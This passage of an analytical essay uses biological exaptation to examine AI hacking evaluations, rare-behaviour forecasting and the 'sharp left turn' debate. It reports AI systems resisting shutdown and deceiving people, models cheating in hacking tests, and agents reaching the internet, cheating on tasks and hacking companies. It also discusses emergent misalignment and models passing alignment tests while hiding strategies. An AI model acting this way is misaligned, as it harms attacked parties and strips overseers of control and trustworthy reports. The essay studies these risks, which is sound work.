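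The index mostly measures how well models write working attacks, and the case for exaptation is stronger for that skill than for finding flaws. Finding flaws is harder to assess because every public benchmark for it is too easy to distinguish the best models. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of computing credits to the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The clearest jump was therefore in writing attacks, which training rewarded less directly than finding flaws if it rewarded ordinary programming. That fits the exaptation account, but it is a single case.

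AISI's own forecasts had similar trouble with dates. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that AISI's estimate of how long the time horizon took to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the slower rate, 16 minutes becomes 45 minutes after a year, and at the faster rate it becomes 94. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that the tests could barely measure them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that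 the direction was consistent across models and methods, but that the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular level.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models could do rather than what the public could get them to do.

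All-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for part of the change on Zero Energy from no successes to only successes, which looks like emergence. The improvement was more gradual when Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category.

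It is less clear that these later successes are still byproducts. Anthropic's statement that it had not explicitly trained the ability was about Mythos Preview, and tests of GPT-6 Astra show what the model can do but not what OpenAI rewarded. Developers have the means to train models to hack, because many of the benchmarks in Epoch's index include a task and an automatic check for success, which is what reinforcement learning needs. If OpenAI rewarded successful attacks, the Astra models' hacking is at least partly an adaptation, and OpenAI's training plans would be better evidence about the next model than the exaptation analogy. A trend line works equally well in either case, because it records what models can do regardless of how they gained the ability.

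### Rare successes

A forecast can also fail because the ability was already there and the test missed it. Suppose that a model succeeds at an attack once in every 150 attempts, and an evaluator tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is

(1 − 1/150)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51

Suppose a model succeeds at a task about once in 150 attempts, and an evaluator runs 100 attempts. The evaluator is slightly more likely than not to see no successes and conclude that the model can't do the task. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 450 attempts. This success rate is realistic, since Opus 4.6's attacks on Firefox succeeded about that rarely. A later model that succeeds often may then seem to have acquired a new ability when it has only become more reliable at an old one.

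*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from small tests. The method estimates the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, which may be tiny but not zero, instead of only checking whether it does. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts will work about once in 49 tries. Jones and colleagues found that real models roughly follow this pattern, and they fit a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a test.

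The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For forecasts of the riskiest single prompt, 72 per cent were that close across all test sizes, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed very widely. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

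This method can forecast dangerous behaviour before anyone has seen it, but only under narrow conditions. The researchers have to specify the behaviour, the model has to stay the same, and the test prompts have to resemble those that people will use. The method cannot find a use nobody thought to test, and it does not predict what the next model will do.

### What evaluators should do

If dangerous abilities can be exaptations, evaluators should test for harmful uses as well as for the skills a developer set out to train. Nobody would have predicted Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox from a list of its developer's training aims. But this advice doesn't depend on the analogy with biology, because anyone responsible for safety has reason to test for harm whatever its origin. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold already refers to what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

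The analogy is more helpful for deciding what to watch between one model and the next. Co-option works on traits that already exist, so the components of a dangerous ability should often appear before the ability itself. For hacking, these include finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack and linking several attacks across a network. Evaluators who track each component separately may get a warning before a model can combine them. A study cited by Nolfi provides some evidence for this in AI, since language models learned to recognise checkmating moves only after they had become good at telling legal moves from illegal ones. The metabolic simulations are a reason for caution, because the closeness of two foods only loosely predicted whether a network could use both. Component skills can show that an ability is within reach, but not when a model will acquire it.

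Evaluators should also repeat their tests when a model gets new tools or more computing power, even if its weights have not changed. Wagner (2020) notes that some exaptations may need no genetic change, such as when a protein that breaks down one antibiotic also breaks down others. A model with fixed weights can likewise gain a use from its surroundings. Direct evidence supports retesting more strongly than this comparison does. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on simulated networks up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected more progress beyond it. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

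Longo and colleagues' argument also supports reserving part of every evaluation for uses nobody has listed in advance. Evaluators can give a model broad access inside a secure environment and read the records of what it does, instead of scoring only the assigned task. AISI's incident shows why the environment has to be secure. AISI also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, which is a separate reason to read the records, since a success may not demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

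Once evaluators find a dangerous capability in one model, they can estimate when others will have it. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best openly available models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Defenders can use that gap as a rough deadline for fixing software before the capability spreads, though AISI cautioned that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

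## How the analogy bears on the sharp left turn argument

Trend lines and tests of component skills give warning only if the next model resembles earlier ones. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he expects this resemblance to break down one day, in what he calls the "sharp left turn". He uses human evolution to argue both that capabilities will leap and that alignment (the match between an AI's goals and what its developers want) will fail to keep up. Only the argument about capabilities is a claim of exaptation.

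### The argument in steps

1. Some developer trains an AI that generalises well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and it becomes a threat to the whole world more or less on its own.
2. The AI does not need explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
3. The AI's alignment fails to generalise along with its capabilities. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms.
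4. Safety training that worked on the weaker system therefore breaks down in the stronger one, which tries to avoid shutdown and deceives people when that is useful.

Soares illustrates the last step with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals stated in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the AI keeps the habits that make its beliefs accurate but loses its willingness to be shut down, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

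The Moon landing example treats the human brain as an exaptation. The brain evolved to solve the problems of ancestral life, and people later used it for rocketry, much as Gould and Vrba said of most of what the brain now does. It is doubtful whether this is a change of use. If selection favoured solving unfamiliar problems in general, then rocketry is one of those problems, and the brain is an adaptation still serving its original function. Soares's point holds either way, because it requires only that an AI can do important things nobody trained it to do. Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox are already an example.

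The condom example illustrates what biologists call evolutionary mismatch, in which an old trait loses its benefit when its surroundings change. The human sex drive motivates people as it always did, but contraception has broken its connection with having children. This is nearly the reverse of exaptation, in which an old trait acquires a new use that helps its bearer.

Soares also argues, without relying on evolution, that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as countless facts about counting apples share the structure of arithmetic. Good reasoning is therefore an "attractor", a state that systems tend to reach from many starting points. But the same reasoning can serve almost any goal, and nothing equally strong pulls an AI's goal towards what developers want. Soares's colleague Eliezer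 Yudkowsky makes the point in terms of feedback, in a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). An AI's false beliefs tend to be corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but there is no such feedback to correct a goal that merely differs from the intended one.

Developers correct a model's behaviour in training, so its goals get some feedback, but several goals can produce the same behaviour there. *IABIED Book Review*, which covers Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describes a case from 2022 in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. The example is small, but it supports the free-parameter argument without relying on biology.

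### Culture and the human leap

Soares's evidence for a sudden change is the arrival of humans, who used machines to far surpass other animals in speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. He does not think an AI would have to redesign itself to make a similar leap, since humans made theirs without being able to redesign their own brains.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. He points out that nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies. Only genes carry information forward, and selection changes them slightly in each generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation pass on some of what it had learned.

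Pope's arithmetic assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, which comes to about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Genetic evolution makes one update in that time. If culture keeps only 1 in 10,000 of the brain's updates, it still gains

1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

updates per generation, so it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is a guess, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The margin is wide enough that an error of a thousandfold would still leave culture about a hundred times faster.

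AI developers have no comparable reserve to draw on, because they don't train billions of short-lived learners and then delete them. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and each leading model uses so much more than the last that recovering everything used on its predecessors would add little. Pope accepts that the human leap happened and was sharp, but he objects to treating it as evidence about AI, where the mechanism behind it is absent.

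Pope still thinks fast progress is possible by two other routes. AIs could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out training data that give them new abilities, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He also expects most alignment techniques to survive such advances, as they have survived past changes in how developers build models.

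Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope explains only part of what culture did. Scientific progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope emphasises sharing, which language models already do well. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and then build on it. An AI that could do all of this in any field might go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

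In 2025, Byrnes judged that public models did not yet have the full set to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake, but the correction lasted only for the current session unless developers trained on it. He expected the missing parts to arrive over more than one training run and perhaps a couple of years, so his view does not require an overnight change.

AI-led research has made the question more pressing in 2026. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, according to passages from the company's report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic calculated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times more than that to double the overall pace of progress, and it attributed the model's above-trend abilities to other causes. In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent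 of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in September that he expected AI to be improving itself within a few years.

Pope's first route is therefore already open, although people still supervise the work. It is harder to tell whether models now have Byrnes's full set. He noted in 2025 that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and AI has since settled several famous ones. But proof-checking programs can supply the judgement in mathematics, and no such program exists for law or military strategy. None of this is obviously exaptation, because developers now deliberately train models to write code and do research.

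### Fitness, breeding and the goals of AI

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the alignment claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains a story, summarised in *IABIED Book Review*, about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce children. The other correctly predicts that humans will want things that used to accompany fitness, such as tasty food, and will keep wanting them after they understand fitness. For example, modern humans eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI towards a goal does not give it that goal.

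Kaj Sotala, one of the writers Byrnes responds to, objects that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never itself the target. The favoured trait can change, as when dark moths did well in sooty English cities and pale ones did well again once the air cleared. In humans, selection favoured a mixture of desires, including those to have sex and care for children, and people still have them. On this view, an AI trained consistently to care about human welfare might keep that aim more reliably than humans have pursued fitness.

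Soares had already answered a similar point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), arguing that most parents would still love their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes. He also accepted that evolution cannot want anything, but this did not reassure him, because an AI might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count. Sotala's objection weakens the claim that humans betrayed a single goal, but not the more modest claim that a stable desire can have very different results in new surroundings.

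Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who gives humans their innate drives 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Her design worked well where she tested it, but humans later created surroundings she had not imagined. The story fits AI better than natural selection does, because developers also design and test. Unlike Ev, who left, developers can also watch their systems at work, and Byrnes concedes that this makes a considerable difference. He worries that people will not be able to follow what an AI is doing once it makes discoveries quickly and on its own.

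Another objection is that training gives more control than natural selection does. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that selection shapes behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Barnett and his co-authors run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but selection and gradient descent do differ in the way they describe.

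Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In the book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so selection sometimes produced a simpler solution, which was to make people honestly friendly. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, and a model can learn to predict friendly speech without being friendly. The dispute is therefore about whether finer control over behaviour also gives finer control over motives, and evidence from human evolution cannot settle that. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also advise care with biological analogies.

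Selective breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders choose both the traits they want and the conditions in which they test for them. Boudry used dogs to argue that people still control which AI systems reproduce. Dogs' motives are also fairly reassuring, since breeders turned wolves into animals that mostly get on well with people. Developers can also correct a model far more precisely than a breeder can correct a dog. But breeding produces side effects that nobody selected for, such as pugs' breathing problems. A breeder who looks only at behaviour may also miss an unwanted motive that has not yet affected it.

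### Recent evidence on alignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest experimental example of such a side effect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, and some of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples instead asked for flawed code for a security class.

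The vocabulary of exaptation is useful for alignment here. Training rewarded insecure code but not hostility to humans, so the hostility looks like a spandrel. The security-class version shows that the hostility depended on the intentions the examples implied, not just on writing bad code. This result supports Soares's view that training can change a model's conduct well outside the tasks it covers. It does not support a left turn, since the model had not become more capable. It also fits badly with the idea that goals vary freely, because the training pushed many kinds of behaviour in the same direction. Perhaps narrow training can spread good conduct in the same way.

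The dispute over Mythos Preview is about what good behaviour proves. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but said it sometimes took concerning actions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places.

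Soares read the same evidence as a warning. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that Anthropic had superficially trained away signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions and then counted their absence as success. Yudkowsky compared the model to a brilliant candidate for the imperial Chinese civil service, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the report, replied that the report said fairly clearly that such methods would be inadequate for superintelligence. He also rejected the view that current alignment means nothing.

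According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, and argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. Mowshowitz largely trusted this conclusion but did not trust the method for later models, because a capable model could pass all the tests with fairly simple strategies if it learned them in training without anyone noticing.

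Soares wrote in 2022 that scores on alignment tests would improve before the left turn and create false confidence. His opponents also expected good scores, so Mythos Preview's are not evidence for or against him. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable for this reason. Soares named some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and, less definitely, an AI passing important capability thresholds without a left turn. Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in hacking without any known collapse in its alignment, which is weak evidence of the second kind.

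Events later in 2026 point the other way. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies in July. These incidents show that misconduct becomes more serious as agents become more capable. But they don't show that a jump in capability changed the agents' goals, which is what the alignment claim predicts.

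### What exaptation adds to the argument

Exaptation supports the step of the sharp left turn argument in which an AI does things nobody trained it to do. The step in which a single AI masters many sciences requires more than exaptation, because most co-option gives a trait only a specific new use. For example, a heron that uses its wings to shade the water doesn't gain other new abilities by doing so. The claim that alignment will fail rests on evolutionary mismatch and the free-parameter argument, and exaptation supports neither.

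Exaptation does not imply sudden change either. Lenski's bacteria took tens of thousands of generations to begin feeding on citrate. Pope and Byrnes both attribute the speed of the human leap to accumulating ideas, so anyone forecasting a similar leap in AI has to identify a process that would accumulate them as fast. AI-led research is the obvious candidate. The speed matters because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, developers can find and correct problems if AI passes through intermediate stages before it can overpower people.

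A new use for a capability also does not imply a bad goal, since the same skill at finding software flaws can serve an attacker or someone repairing the software. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with strange goals might be safe, because it could still follow instructions in the situations that matter. Soares needs separate evidence that such an AI would not follow instructions in those situations, and experiments on how training shapes a model's behavior are a better source of that evidence than the history of human evolution.
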